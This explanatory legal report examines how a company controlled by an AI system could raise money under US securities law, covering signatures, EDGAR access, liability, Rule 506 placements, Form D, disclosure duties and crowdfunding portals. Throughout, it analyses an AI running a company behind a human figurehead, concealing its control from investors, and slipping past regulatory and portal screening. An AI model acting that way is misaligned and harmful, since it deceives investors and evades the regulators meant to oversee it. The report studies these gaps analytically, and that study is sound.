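The proposal would end state registration requirements for every offering registered with the SEC, which would directly help some first-time issuers. States could still prosecute fraud, but they could no longer review an unlisted offering before it went on sale. Shell companies and penny-stock issuers could still use Form S-1 and would also benefit. For a company selling its own unlisted securities, the SEC's staff would then be the only government reviewers.

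The SEC is also collecting ideas for changing the IPO process. Platt has urged it to abolish staff review of IPO filings or let companies opt out. The SEC could allow opting out by letting companies that rely on the 20-day rule leave out the price. Studies have found no convincing evidence that the staff's comments make IPO disclosure much more informative. Platt argues that early issuers needed the staff's help and had little to fear from lawsuits, whereas today's issuers have expert advisers and face a real threat of class actions. The point about lawsuits is weaker for an AI-controlled company, because investors could not sue the system that decided what to disclose.

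## Who must sign a securities filing, and what do they risk?

Investors can sue the people who sign a false registration statement, among others. Section 6(a) of the Securities Act requires signatures from the issuer, its principal executive, financial and accounting officers, and a majority of its directors or "persons performing similar functions". A foreign issuer also needs the signature of an authorised representative in the United States. Under the instructions to Form S-1, one person who holds several of these positions can sign for all of them by stating each capacity in which they sign.

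### Could a company without human officers sign?

The phrase "persons performing similar functions" covers businesses that have no conventional board, such as LLCs run by managers. If an issuer has neither a board nor anyone in a comparable role, Section 6(a) says that a majority of "the persons or board having the power of management" must sign.

This flexibility does not extend to software, because every version of the requirement calls for a "person". A company counts as a person, so an LLC managed by another LLC could perhaps offer its manager's signature, but somebody would have to sign for the manager. When a corporation is the general partner of a limited partnership, for example, Form S-1 requires a majority of the corporation's directors to sign. Following the chain of companies normally leads to human beings, but it never would with Bayern's two LLCs that own each other.

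If software alone had the power of management, there would be no persons to form the majority that must sign. An issuer could argue that the requirement then does not apply, but a court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would let a company sell shares to the public with nobody from management answerable for the filing. Section 6(a) also provides no substitute for the three named officers. Even American CryptoFed, which said it had no management, had two organisers who took officers' titles to deal with the SEC.

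Section 6(a) therefore requires at least one human in practice, but it doesn't require that human to make the company's decisions. The SEC could argue that a person who decides nothing is not the "principal executive officer". But it would then have to say who is, and no other human in an AI-controlled company would fit the description better.

### What a signature shows

A signature on EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, is a typed name. The federal regulation *Signatures*, in the eCFR, also requires that by the time of filing, each signatory sign a separate page adopting the typed name as their signature. The company keeps that page for five years and gives the SEC a copy only on request.

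Signatories had to sign the page by hand until December 2020, when the SEC changed the rule after three law firms petitioned it during the pandemic. The SEC's *Electronic Signatures in Regulation S-T Rule 302* (2020) sets four conditions for an electronic signature. The signatory must present a credential that authenticates their identity, and the signing process must reasonably prevent them from falsely denying later that they signed, tie the signature to the document, and record the time. Before first signing this way, a person must sign a paper by hand agreeing that their electronic signature is as binding as a handwritten one.

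The SEC did not require a particular technology or identity document. The company arranges the identity check and stores the evidence, so in an AI-controlled company the AI system could hold the only proof that a human signed. The SEC received about 644,000 electronic filings in 2019 and is unlikely to request the signature pages for most typed signatures. Even a genuine signature page shows only that the signatory had a chance to review the filing.

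### What EDGAR access shows

Before filing anything, a company must use Form ID to apply for access to EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system. An "authorized individual", meaning someone with legal power to bind the company, signs a copy in front of a notary, and the company uploads it. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume I)* (2025) allows remote online notaries if the law of a US state or territory recognises them. Foreign applicants may use the local equivalent of a notary.

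A notary confirms who is signing and has no duty to find out who runs the company. SEC staff review the Form ID, may ask for supporting documents and do not approve every application. They reject vague job titles such as "officer". Applicants must disclose whether the people named on the form have convictions or bans for securities violations, and they risk prosecution for lying. The staff have little time to look into each company because they receive about 82,483 of these forms a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks Comments on Extending EDGAR Access Form ID* (2026).

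Since 15 September 2025, everyone who acts for a company on EDGAR has also needed individual credentials from Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2025), a guide for small companies, explains that a company must have at least two account administrators, or one if the same individual is its sole owner, director and officer. The SEC discontinued the old EDGAR passwords that December, according to its *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026).

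The new credentials are better at identifying an account than a human being. To get them, a person supplies an email address, creates a password and chooses a second login step, such as a code sent by text message. Login.gov also has a stricter service that generally requires a driving licence, passport or similar document. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024), the release that adopted the new system, says EDGAR uses the less strict service.

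The SEC lets software submit filings directly but tries to link each one to an individual. The software must present a digital token belonging to a particular user, who must log in every 30 days to generate a new one. Commenters asked for tokens that represented whole organisations, but the SEC refused because it wanted to know which individual had made each filing. Workiva, a filing-software company, warned that organisations would share the tokens anyway, so a token might not show who had filed. The SEC replied that it expected filers to follow the rules, which forbid people to share their credentials. An AI system could therefore prepare and submit a company's filings while a human did little more than log in once a month to renew the token.

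The notary is the only outsider in this process whose job is to confirm a particular human's identity, and this normally happens once, when the company applies for access. The person who appears before the notary does not have to be one of the people who later sign the registration statement. That person may hold only a power of attorney, which the grantor must also have signed before a notary. The account administrators may work for an outside filing agent. Ordinary companies routinely use these arrangements, so the SEC can infer little from them about whether an AI system is in charge.

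### A $40 million example

Besides the signers, directors, underwriters and accountants, section 11 in the U.S. Code covers anyone who performs functions similar to a director's and anyone who agrees to be named in the filing as a future director. Buyers do not have to prove that a defendant meant to deceive them. They also don't have to show that they relied on the false statement, unless they bought after the company had published earnings covering at least 12 months after the filing's effective date. They must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering.

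Suppose an AI-controlled company sells 5 million shares at $20 each, and its registration statement describes a large customer contract that does not exist. The truth comes out, and the shares are worth $12 when the investors sue. If they all still hold their shares, the damages are:

5,000,000 × ($20 − $12) = $40,000,000

An investor who sold at $15 before the suit would recover $5 a share instead of $8. One who sold during the suit would recover $3 if the price was $17, but still only $8 if it was below $12. An investor who paid $26 on the open market would still have their loss measured from the $20 offering price. If the defendants proved that $3 of the fall had another cause, such as a general market decline, total damages would drop to $25 million.

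The company owes the full amount, and so generally does every other defendant without a defence, because section 11 makes them jointly and severally liable. Investors can collect everything from whichever defendant has money, and that defendant can then seek contributions from the others. An underwriter's liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it distributed, so a firm that distributed 1 million of these shares would owe at most $20 million.

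A 1995 law gives more protection to outside directors, broadly those who do not work for the company. Unless they knowingly broke the law, they owe only a share of the damages proportional to their responsibility. If damages were $40 million, a director whom the court found 5 percent responsible would owe $2 million. If other defendants could not pay, the court could add up to half that amount, for a total of at most $3 million. The law makes an exception for investors worth less than $200,000 whose damages exceed a tenth of their net worth. An outside director can be liable for everything these investors fail to collect from the other defendants.

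A figurehead who signs as chief executive could not use this rule, because he is an officer of the company. If the company called him an outside director instead, it would still need a principal executive officer under section 6(a) to register its shares, and whoever took that post would be exposed to the full $40 million.

### People behind the company

Section 15 of the Act extends liability to anyone who controls a person liable under section 11 or 12, whether through share ownership, agency or some other means. The controller owes as much as the controlled person. SEC rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. If a human secretly told the AI system what to do, investors could sue that human under section 15 even though the filing never mentioned them.

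The section is less useful if the AI system itself makes the decisions, because the system has the power that the SEC describes but is not a "person". Investors would have to pursue whoever set up the system. An operator who chose the system's goals and could replace it is a plausible controller, but a developer that only licensed a general-purpose model to the company is a much less plausible one, even if it could cut off access.

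Controllers also have a defence that the issuer lacks. They are not liable if they neither knew nor had reasonable ground to believe that the facts behind the company's liability existed. An operator who started the system and stopped watching it could try to use this defence. Investors would argue that anyone who lets software sell shares unsupervised should expect false statements, but that general expectation may not be reasonable ground to believe that a particular contract was invented.

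The SEC, unlike investors, can also bring a case against anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation. This could include a figurehead or an operator who ignored obvious warnings.

### Certifying the reports that follow

A company that files a registration statement must usually file annual and quarterly reports afterward. Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require the chief executive and the chief financial officer, or whoever performs similar functions, to certify those reports.

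Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management. Nobody can sign this certification for them under a power of attorney. It is subject to the same eCFR rules on typed names and separate signature pages as other EDGAR signatures.

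Section 906 requires a shorter statement that the report complies with the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's finances, and it carries its own criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is also wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

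Both penalties depend on what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under these provisions. Five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A figurehead in an AI-controlled company could make the same denial more convincingly, because there might be no human colleague to contradict him. Prosecutors could still look for messages in which the AI system told him what it was doing.

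He would have more trouble with section 302, which requires him to certify that he has reviewed the report. If he has not read it, he knows that the certification is false, even if he has no idea what is wrong with the accounts. The SEC could sue him for the false certification, and prosecutors could consider a charge under the general laws against false statements. Federal courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a defendant believed that something was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out.

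These certifications come too late to protect the first investors. The S-1 does not require them, and a company can collect its $100 million months before its first report is due. If it then never filed a report, it would break the law, but its officers would not have certified anything.

### Signing without understanding

Section 11 applies from the first sale and does not depend on what the signer knew. The figurehead's only realistic defence is due diligence, which means showing that he reasonably investigated the filing and reasonably believed it was true. He does not have to investigate material that an expert prepared or certified, such as audited accounts, but he must show that he did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to.

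The leading case on this defence is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), in which bond buyers sued after the issuer, a builder of bowling alleys, went bankrupt. Two of its founders had little formal education and probably could not have followed the prospectus. The federal court in New York held that a director who signs is liable whether or not he read or understood the document. Another director had joined the board about a month before the bonds went on sale and had relied on what the company's officers told him. The defence protected him from liability for the audited figures, because he trusted the auditors, but not for the rest, because he had checked nothing.

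A human who signs what an AI system wrote without understanding it is in much the same position as the two founders. He would probably be liable for the invented customer contract, because a phone call to the customer might have exposed it. If the falsehood were in the audited accounts, he might well avoid liability.

He could try calling the AI system an expert, but section 11 reserves that role for a "person" who has agreed to be named in the filing. He might do slightly better with an SEC rule that lets a court consider whether a signer reasonably relied on officers, employees and "others" whose duties should have given them knowledge of the facts. Even if "others" could include software, he would have to explain why it was reasonable to accept its output unchecked. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong*, an article for clients that cites no cases,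 warns that liability for AI drafting errors stays with the issuer and its lawyers. That overstates section 11, which does not make lawyers liable just for drafting a filing, but the article is right that using AI gives the issuer no defence.

A signer who checked the AI system's claims against bank records, contracts and calls to customers would have a much better defence. It is less clear how a court would treat a signer who had a second AI system check the first one's work and read only the second system's conclusions.

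### What can investors take from a figurehead?

Suppose the figurehead earns $3,000 a month for signing and has $50,000 in savings. His savings would cover about an eighth of 1 percent of the $40 million. Once a judgment exceeds what he can ever pay, a larger one costs him nothing more, so he has no more reason to investigate a $100 million offering than a $1 million one. Investors' lawyers would probably pursue the company's remaining cash and, if the audited figures were wrong, its auditor.

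He would still have a lot to lose relative to his means. Bankruptcy generally does not erase debts for securities violations, so investors could pursue part of his wages for years. This should deter a poor man who understands the risk, but somebody willing to sign a document he cannot follow may not know about section 11. A company could also offset the risk by paying him more or buying liability insurance, though an insurer would probably want to question him first.

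Section 11 gives a nervous figurehead a reason to expose the company, which is a risk for an AI system that relies on one human signatory. He avoids liability if, before the registration statement takes effect, he resigns and tells both the company and the SEC in writing that he will not be responsible for it. If the statement took effect without his knowledge, perhaps because the AI system added his name, he can still avoid liability by doing the same as soon as he finds out and giving reasonable public notice.

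## Can a private placement raise money without a responsible human?

Section 11 liability applies only to registration statements, so a company that sells its securities privately does not need a human willing to accept it. Most such companies rely on Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which sets no limit on the amount they raise. SEC staff do not review the offering beforehand, and state regulators cannot review it, though they can require a notice and a fee.

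### Two versions of the rule

The eCFR's *Regulation D* contains two versions of Rule 506. Under Rule 506(b), a company may not advertise, but it can sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 other buyers in any 90-day period, if each of those other buyers can judge the investment, alone or with a knowledgeable representative.

A company that sells to even one non-accredited buyer must give that buyer much the same information as it would in a registered or Regulation A offering, including financial statements. The rules don't specify any information that it must give accredited investors, so a company that sells only to them does not have to write the description of its management that a registration statement would contain.

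Under Rule 506(c), a company may advertise to anyone, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. Rule 506(d) bars a company from using either version of Rule 506 if people connected with it have certain convictions or bans.

The advertising ban in Rule 506(b) would probably be a bigger obstacle for an AI system than for most founders. SEC staff are more likely to treat an offer as private if the company or its broker already had a substantive relationship with the investor. Human founders can approach former colleagues and earlier backers, but an AI system that emailed 10,000 strangers would almost certainly be advertising. Rule 506(c) suits an AI system better because it allows advertising.

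### How much money private placements raise

The SEC's *Staff Report* for fiscal year 2025 gives totals for the 12 months to June 2025, leaving out investment funds:

| Route | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c) | $24 billion |
| Initial public offerings | $47 billion |
| Other registered offerings | $1.4 trillion |

Companies raised more than eight times as much under Rule 506 as in IPOs, though established public companies raised far more through other registered offerings. Investment funds raised another $2 trillion under Rule 506. *Public & Private Offerings* (Dunshee, 2026) reports SEC figures for calendar 2025 that include funds. That year, 34,553 Regulation D offerings raised $2.4 trillion, and 374 IPOs raised over $70 billion.

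The private totals are too low, according to freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business* (2026), because many investment banks steer companies instead to section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires no filing with the SEC. That section exempts any sale that does not involve a public offering.

A new company with no track record would not look unusual in this market. Over a three-year period, 82 percent of the operating companies that used Regulation D and disclosed their age were less than three years old.

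### Form D, item by item

Form D is the only notice that Regulation D requires a company to file with the SEC, and there is no filing fee. The company must file it within 15 days after the first sale, so it may already have the investors' money by the deadline. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) defines the date of first sale as the day the first investor becomes irrevocably committed to invest.

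The SEC's *Form D* has sixteen items:

- Items 1 and 2 cover the company's name, legal form, place and year of formation, and address.
- Item 3 covers "related persons": executive officers, directors, people who perform similar functions, and anyone who has acted as a promoter in the past five years.
- Items 4 and 5 cover the industry and the range of the company's revenue, which it may decline to disclose.
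- Items 6 to 11 cover the exemption claimed, the date of first sale, the expected duration, the type of security, any connection with a merger, and the minimum investment.
- Item 12 covers anyone paid to find buyers.
- Items 13 and 14 cover the amount on offer, the amount sold so far and the number of investors, including any who are not accredited.
- Items 15 and 16 cover commissions, finders' fees and any proceeds that will go to the people named in Item 3.

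Form D has no item for who owns the company or who makes its decisions. The SEC once accepted a temporary version alongside it that required the names of anyone who owned 10 percent or more, according to an earlier edition of the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice*.

Rule 503 requires "a person duly authorized by the issuer" to sign Form D. This can be the company's lawyer, so no officer or director has to sign. The company also needs a human to appear before a notary to get access to EDGAR. By submitting the form, the company appoints the SEC's Secretary and state officials to accept legal papers for it. Investors could therefore begin a lawsuit over the offering even if they found nobody at the company's address.

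A company that never files Form D does not automatically lose its exemption. Rule 506 makes the exemption depend on conditions in Rules 501 and 502, but the duty to file is in Rule 503. Under Rule 507, a company loses the right to use Rule 506 only if a court has issued an order against it, a predecessor or an affiliate for failing to file, and the SEC can waive this disqualification. Not filing still breaks SEC rules, and states that require a copy of the form may impose penalties. But buyers could not demand their money back under section 12 because of the missing filing, although they could if the company had advertised an offering under Rule 506(b).

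### What could a company with no human officers write?

Item 3 is the difficult part of Form D. It has boxes for executive officers, directors and promoters, and a space to clarify the answer. Rule 501 defines an executive officer as the president, certain vice presidents, and any other officer or "person" who makes policy for the company. Software that makes policy is not a person, so leaving it out would not breach the definition.

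In Bayern's scheme, the founder who sets up an LLC and then withdraws would count as a promoter. For the next five years, an accurate Form D would list that founder and perhaps note in the space for clarification that the company had no officers or directors. After five years, if nobody else had promoted the company, there might be no human left to list. A lawyer could still sign the form if willing to act on instructions from software.

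The Rule 506 exemption does not require a company to have an officer to list on Form D. But the form is public, and leaving blank the section where other companies name their managers would draw questions from regulators and journalists. Inventing an officer would be much more dangerous than admitting that there was none, because intentional misstatements on the form are a federal crime.

A company can complete Form D more easily if it has a figurehead president. The definition of "executive officer" includes the president by title, even if they don't make policy, so the form can accurately list a president who follows an AI system's instructions. If part of the proceeds will pay his salary of $3,000 a month, Item 16 must include those payments, but the completed form would still look ordinary.

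### Who is an accredited investor?

An individual usually qualifies in one of three ways:

- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, not counting their main home
- an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year
- a professional credential that the SEC has approved

In 2020 the SEC approved three licences that qualify their holders as accredited investors. They cover general securities representatives, sellers of private offerings and investment adviser representatives. About 13 percent of the US population qualifies as accredited investors, mostly through net worth.

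Directors and executive officers of the issuer also qualify as accredited investors, regardless of their wealth, on the theory that insiders know enough to protect themselves. The figurehead with $50,000 in savings would therefore qualify in his own company's offering.

Banks, insurers and registered brokers qualify as accredited investors regardless of size. A corporation, partnership or LLC needs more than $5 million in total assets and must not have been formed just to buy the securities on offer. An entity also qualifies if all its owners are accredited. The issuer need only reasonably believe that a buyer fits one of the categories.

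### Verification by the size of the investment

Until 2025 most companies avoided Rule 506(c), partly because it requires them to verify that investors are accredited. The rule lists methods that always suffice for individuals, such as reviewing two years of tax forms, checking bank statements and a credit report, or obtaining written confirmation from a broker, investment adviser, lawyer or accountant. Many investors dislike handing over such documents.

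The law firm Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff on 6 March 2025 to accept a large minimum investment as evidence that a buyer is accredited, and the staff agreed six days later. According to the law firm Dechert, the minimum is $200,000 for an individual and $1 million for a legal entity. The buyer must state in writing that it is accredited and that no third party is financing the investment, and the issuer must have no actual knowledge that either statement is false. Latham & Watkins predicted in *Latham Letter Begins New Era for Private Capital Fundraising* (2025) that companies would make full use of the method, though the firm advises companies that raise money this way and so had reason to be enthusiastic.

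An AI system could do all this itself by setting the minimum, collecting the two statements and checking that the money arrived. It would need at most 50 individual investors to raise $10 million. The limit on "actual knowledge" is harder to apply to software. If the system had gathered data suggesting that a buyer had borrowed the money from a relative, a court would have to decide whether storing that data meant the company had actual knowledge of the loan.

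Fifty investors are also too few to force the company into regular SEC reporting. According to Compute Law Blog, that duty generally begins when a company has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by 2,000 people, or by 500 who are not accredited. A company below those thresholds that has never registered an offering or listed its shares does not have to file the annual report that a chief executive must certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

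### A test for investors

The pool of accredited investors may soon grow. On 30 September 2026 the SEC requested comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam, to be developed by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, describes a two-hour exam with about 75 multiple-choice questions and a fee of around $100. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it.

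The SEC also requested comments on accepting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners, and holders of FINRA's investment banking and research analyst licences. *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the accountants' professional body supports the idea. The comment periods ran for 60 days from publication in the Federal Register. On 30 November, *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) still described the change as forthcoming.

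People who understand investments but have little money to lose could become accredited by passing an exam. Few of them could meet a $200,000 minimum, so a company would have to verify their status in another way, perhaps by checking the exam result. An AI model could probably answer the questions, but it could not become accredited by doing so, because the present rule on credentials applies only to a "natural person".

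### The investors' own inquiries

All these rules concern the buyer. Apart from the screen for past offenders, Rule 506 has almost no test of whether the issuer's managers are competent, honest or human. Congress and the SEC have assumed that accredited investors can look after themselves, so most of the scrutiny in a private placement comes from the questions those investors choose to ask.

Professional investors ask many. The SEC's staff report gives typical numbers for a start-up raising a first round of $3–4 million:

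1. The founders contact more than 200 investors.
2. They hold more than 60 first meetings.
3. Between 20 and 30 investors meet them again.
4. Five to seven begin a detailed investigation.
5. One or two offer acceptable terms.

An AI system could easily handle the first step and could prepare documents for the fourth. The meetings are a more serious obstacle. A venture capitalist choosing among founders will want to know why this person started this business, and a figurehead would have to keep up a convincing answer through several conversations. After investing, over 63 percent of venture capital firms speak with their portfolio companies at least once a week.

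Wealthy individuals may be less demanding. They often invest their own money without a staff of analysts, and 78 percent of deals by these "angel" investors back first-time chief executives, so an unknown name would not deter them. An investor who responds to an advertisement and sends $200,000 may never ask for a meeting. But they have good reason to investigate, because the investment is large and buyers in a Rule 506 offering cannot freely resell their securities and may have to hold them for a year or more.

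An openly AI-run company could avoid the problem of the unconvincing figurehead by telling investors that software was in charge and inviting them to question the software. Some would refuse, but those curious about autonomous businesses might see the software's control as the attraction.

### Could an AI-controlled company be the buyer?

The definition of an accredited investor does little to exclude AI-controlled companies. A corporation or LLC with more than $5 million in assets qualifies, and no provision requires a human to choose its investments. Debts do not reduce the total, so a company that had just borrowed $6 million by selling notes would meet the asset test even though it had no net worth. It could then invest the money in another issuer's private placement.

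The SEC requires a qualified decision-maker for some other buyers. A trust qualifies under its own asset test only if a sophisticated "person" directs the purchase, and a family office (a firm that manages one family's wealth) must have a knowledgeable "person" directing the investment. Software would not satisfy either condition. The SEC evidently assumed that a company with $5 million in assets would have competent people working for it.

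The test based on owners gives odd results for Bayern's structures. If two LLCs own each other, each is accredited if the other is, so arguably both qualify. An LLC with no members arguably qualifies too, because it has no owner who fails the test. A court would probably reject both arguments, because the provision is meant to let a group of accredited people invest through an entity, and the SEC's note describes looking through the entity to its human owners.

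AI-controlled buyers might read an offering document more carefully than most people do. But if the same AI system controlled both the issuer and the buyer, the purchase would involve no independent scrutiny, and presenting it to other investors as a sign of outside confidence would be misleading.

### Is it fraud to hide that an AI is in control?

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 applies to exempt offerings as well as registered ones. It prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and it prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

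No rule specifically requires a company to disclose that an AI system makes its decisions. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which issuers would define what they mean by AI and disclose how the board oversees it. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce were sceptical, and the SEC had not proposed such a rule by May 2026. Whether a company must disclose the AI's role therefore depends on whether that role is material and on what else the company has told investors.

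AI control would very probably be material in a young company, because its investors have little to judge except whoever is in charge. Who makes the decisions also affects the risk. An AI system, unlike a human chief executive, cannot go to prison for stealing the money. The system may depend on a model that its developer can alter or withdraw, and the company's legal structure may be untested.

The SEC's cases on "AI washing", or false claims about the use of AI, support the same conclusion. In January 2025, it charged the restaurant technology company Presto Automation with failing to disclose that its voice-ordering product used another firm's technology and needed substantial human help. In that case and in Nate's, the SEC treated the division of work between humans and software as something investors needed to know. An AI-controlled company with a figurehead would be hiding its software's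 role rather than exaggerating it, as those companies did, but a reasonable investor could care just as much.

The argument that an AI's role is immaterial is stronger when a human retains real power. Many executives now take advice from AI systems, and a company need not report each time its chief executive accepts a recommendation. If she can reject the advice and sometimes does, investors have the responsible human they expected. There is no agreed point at which an adviser becomes the controller, so a company near the boundary could reasonably argue that it had nothing to disclose.

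A company does not always have to volunteer a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 dealing with misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. An AI-controlled company that described its product and said nothing about management might try to rely on this ruling, though some courts have held that a company selling its own shares must disclose material facts or refrain from selling.

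Very few companies could raise money without describing their management, and a pitch usually includes a page about the team. If that page says that the figurehead "leads strategy", it is false. Giving only his name, title and career would be a half-truth, because readers will assume that a chief executive runs the company. Setting up a figurehead to deceive investors could also violate the separate parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes.

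Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent or recklessness, which would be difficult if the AI system had written the pitch and the figurehead had not read it. The SEC can bring some fraud claims under section 17(a) of the Securities Act by proving only negligence. Concealment alone would not cancel the exemption, because honesty toward accredited investors is not one of Rule 506's conditions. Buyers therefore could not reclaim their money under section 12 on that ground.

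An investor can improve their legal position by asking in writing who makes the company's decisions and whether any human can overrule the AI system. A refusal to answer would be informative. If the company named the figurehead, the investor could sue over a specific false statement instead of having to base a claim on the company's silence.

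## What do crowdfunding and Regulation A require of a small issuer?

Regulation Crowdfunding and Regulation A both let a small company sell securities to the general public without registering them. Under Regulation Crowdfunding, the company must sell through an online intermediary, which screens the company. Under Regulation A, it can sell directly, but only after SEC staff have reviewed its disclosure.

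### How much can crowdfunding raise?

The eCFR's *Regulation Crowdfunding, General Rules and Regulations* (2026) lets a company sell up to $5 million of securities in 12 months. Accredited investors can buy as much as they like. Everyone else has a personal limit, which covers all the crowdfunding offerings they buy into over 12 months:

- If either their income or their net worth is below $124,000, they can invest 5 percent of the larger figure, or $2,500 if that is more.
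- If both are $124,000 or more, they can invest 10 percent of the larger figure, up to $124,000.

Someone who earns $60,000 and has a net worth of $40,000 can therefore invest $3,000. Someone who earns $150,000 and has a net worth of $300,000 can invest $30,000. The intermediary may accept the investor's own figures unless it has reason to doubt them.

If each investor put in $2,500, a company would need 2,000 investors to raise the full $5 million. It would probably need more, because the average investment in 2024 was only $1,500, according to the SEC's staff report for fiscal year 2025. Human founders may get tired of answering thousands of small investors, but an AI system could do it cheaply. It would also avoid the long meetings that venture capitalists expect.

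Most companies raise far less than the limit. The median amount raised in 2024 was $114,000, and all crowdfunding issuers together raised $235 million in the year to June 2025. The median offering lasts about four months.

Estimates of crowdfunding's success rate vary with what they count. *The IPO Pipeline Begins in the Exempt Markets* (2026) reports that 78.8 percent of launched offerings were completed. It is a letter to an SEC advisory committee from Crowdfund Capital Advisors, whose principals helped design the crowdfunding law. But in a survey that the SEC's staff cite, only 11 percent of small businesses that applied for crowdfunding received any money. The survey may include applicants who never launched an offering. Companies can also make an offering easier to complete by setting a low target and accepting more than that.

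### Which companies are eligible?

The issuer must be a legal person formed under the law of a US state or territory or the District of Columbia. It is ineligible if it already files regular reports with the SEC, is an investment company, or has failed to file its crowdfunding reports for the past two years. Certain past misconduct by people connected with the issuer also disqualifies it.

None of these conditions concerns who makes the company's decisions. An LLC set up by Bayern's method could meet them, at least on paper.

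The company must also have a specific business plan, and that plan cannot be to merge with a company it has not yet identified. This could be a problem for an AI system that wanted money for whatever opportunities it might find later. The company must describe in reasonable detail how it will use the proceeds and, if it has several possible uses, explain how it might choose among them. An AI system that planned to invest the money in other companies' shares would risk making its issuer an investment company, which cannot use the exemption.

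### Who signs Form C?

Before the offering begins, the company files its disclosure on the SEC's *Form C*. The form needs the same signatures as a registration statement, so a company with no human officers would again have difficulty supplying them, and a company with one figurehead could again have him sign in every capacity. Intentional misstatements are a federal crime.

Form C requires much more information about the people involved than the Form D filed after a private placement. The company must describe the business experience of each director and officer over the past three years, and name anyone who holds 20 percent or more of the votes. Under the instructions, a person's holding includes shares whose votes they can direct indirectly. The company would therefore have to name a human who secretly told the figurehead how to vote, but not an AI system that did the same, because the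 requirement covers only a "person".

The Securities Act lets crowdfunding investors sue the issuer over a material falsehood, and it counts directors and the principal officers as issuers, so they can be sued personally. They can escape liability by proving that they did not know about the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. A figurehead who signed without reading would struggle to prove the second part. If investors lost the full $5 million, a figurehead with $50,000 in savings could cover 1 percent of the loss.

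### What must an accountant check?

The financial statements depend on the size of the offering:

| Size of offering | Financial statements |
|---|---|
| Up to $124,000 | Certified by the principal executive officer, along with figures from the company's tax return |
| Over $124,000, up to $618,000 | Reviewed by an independent accountant |
| Over $618,000, up to $1,235,000 | Reviewed if the company is new to crowdfunding, otherwise audited |
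| Over $1,235,000 | Audited |

These offering sizes include anything the company raised through crowdfunding in the previous 12 months. If a company will accept more than its target, its offering size is based on the maximum it will accept, so it cannot avoid an audit by setting a low target.

A review is much less thorough than an audit. The accountant questions management and looks for odd figures, but does not normally check the company's figures against bank records or contracts. A new AI-controlled company could raise more than $1.2 million without an audit, although somebody would still have to answer the accountant's questions.

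The smallest offerings do not require an accountant. Instead, the chief executive certifies that the financial statements are "true and complete in all material respects". Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley certification, this one is not limited to what the officer knows, so a figurehead who signed it would be vouching for accounts he might not understand.

### The portal as gatekeeper

A company must run its whole offering through one intermediary, either a registered broker or a funding portal. A portal is a website that registers with the SEC and joins FINRA. It may not recommend investments or handle investors' money.

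Under the eCFR rules, the intermediary must run a background check on the company and on every officer, director and holder of 20 percent or more of the votes. The check must cover any history of securities enforcement. The intermediary must turn the company away if it reasonably believes that:

- the company or one of these people is disqualified
- the company or the offering presents a potential for fraud or otherwise raises concerns about investor protection
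- it cannot adequately assess the risk of fraud

The last ground is unusually strong because a portal must refuse an issuer it finds hard to assess, while the SEC's staff have no general power to block a registered offering for that reason. If the portal learns of a problem after the offering has started, it must cancel the offering and have the money returned.

On most other matters, the intermediary may rely on what the company tells it unless it has reason to doubt it. Portals usually earn a percentage of what their issuers raise, so turning an issuer away costs them money.

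The company's disclosure must be public for at least 21 days before any sale. If the offering runs through a funding portal, a bank, credit union or broker holds the investors' money and releases it only once commitments reach the target. Investors can normally cancel until 48 hours before the deadline, and they get their money back if the company misses its target. The refund protects them less when the target is low, because a company that wants $5 million can set a target of $50,000 and keep whatever it raises once it reaches that amount.

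The platform must also have a public discussion channel where investors can question the company. An AI system could easily answer most questions there, but if someone asked who made the company's decisions, a false answer would be visible to the public.

### How well do portals screen issuers?

In its first enforcement case under Regulation Crowdfunding, in September 2021, the SEC alleged that Robert Shumake had concealed his role in controlling two cannabis and hemp companies because his criminal conviction might put investors off. The companies raised nearly $2 million through the portal TruCrowd, and Shumake and two associates allegedly diverted investors' money for their own use. The SEC also sued TruCrowd and its chief executive, Vincent Petrescu, for failing to act on warning signs that included Shumake's involvement and criminal record.

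The portal in the Shumake case allegedly ignored clues about a hidden controller with a criminal record. An AI-controlled company would also have a hidden controller, but the AI would have no criminal record, so a portal screening the company might find no clues.

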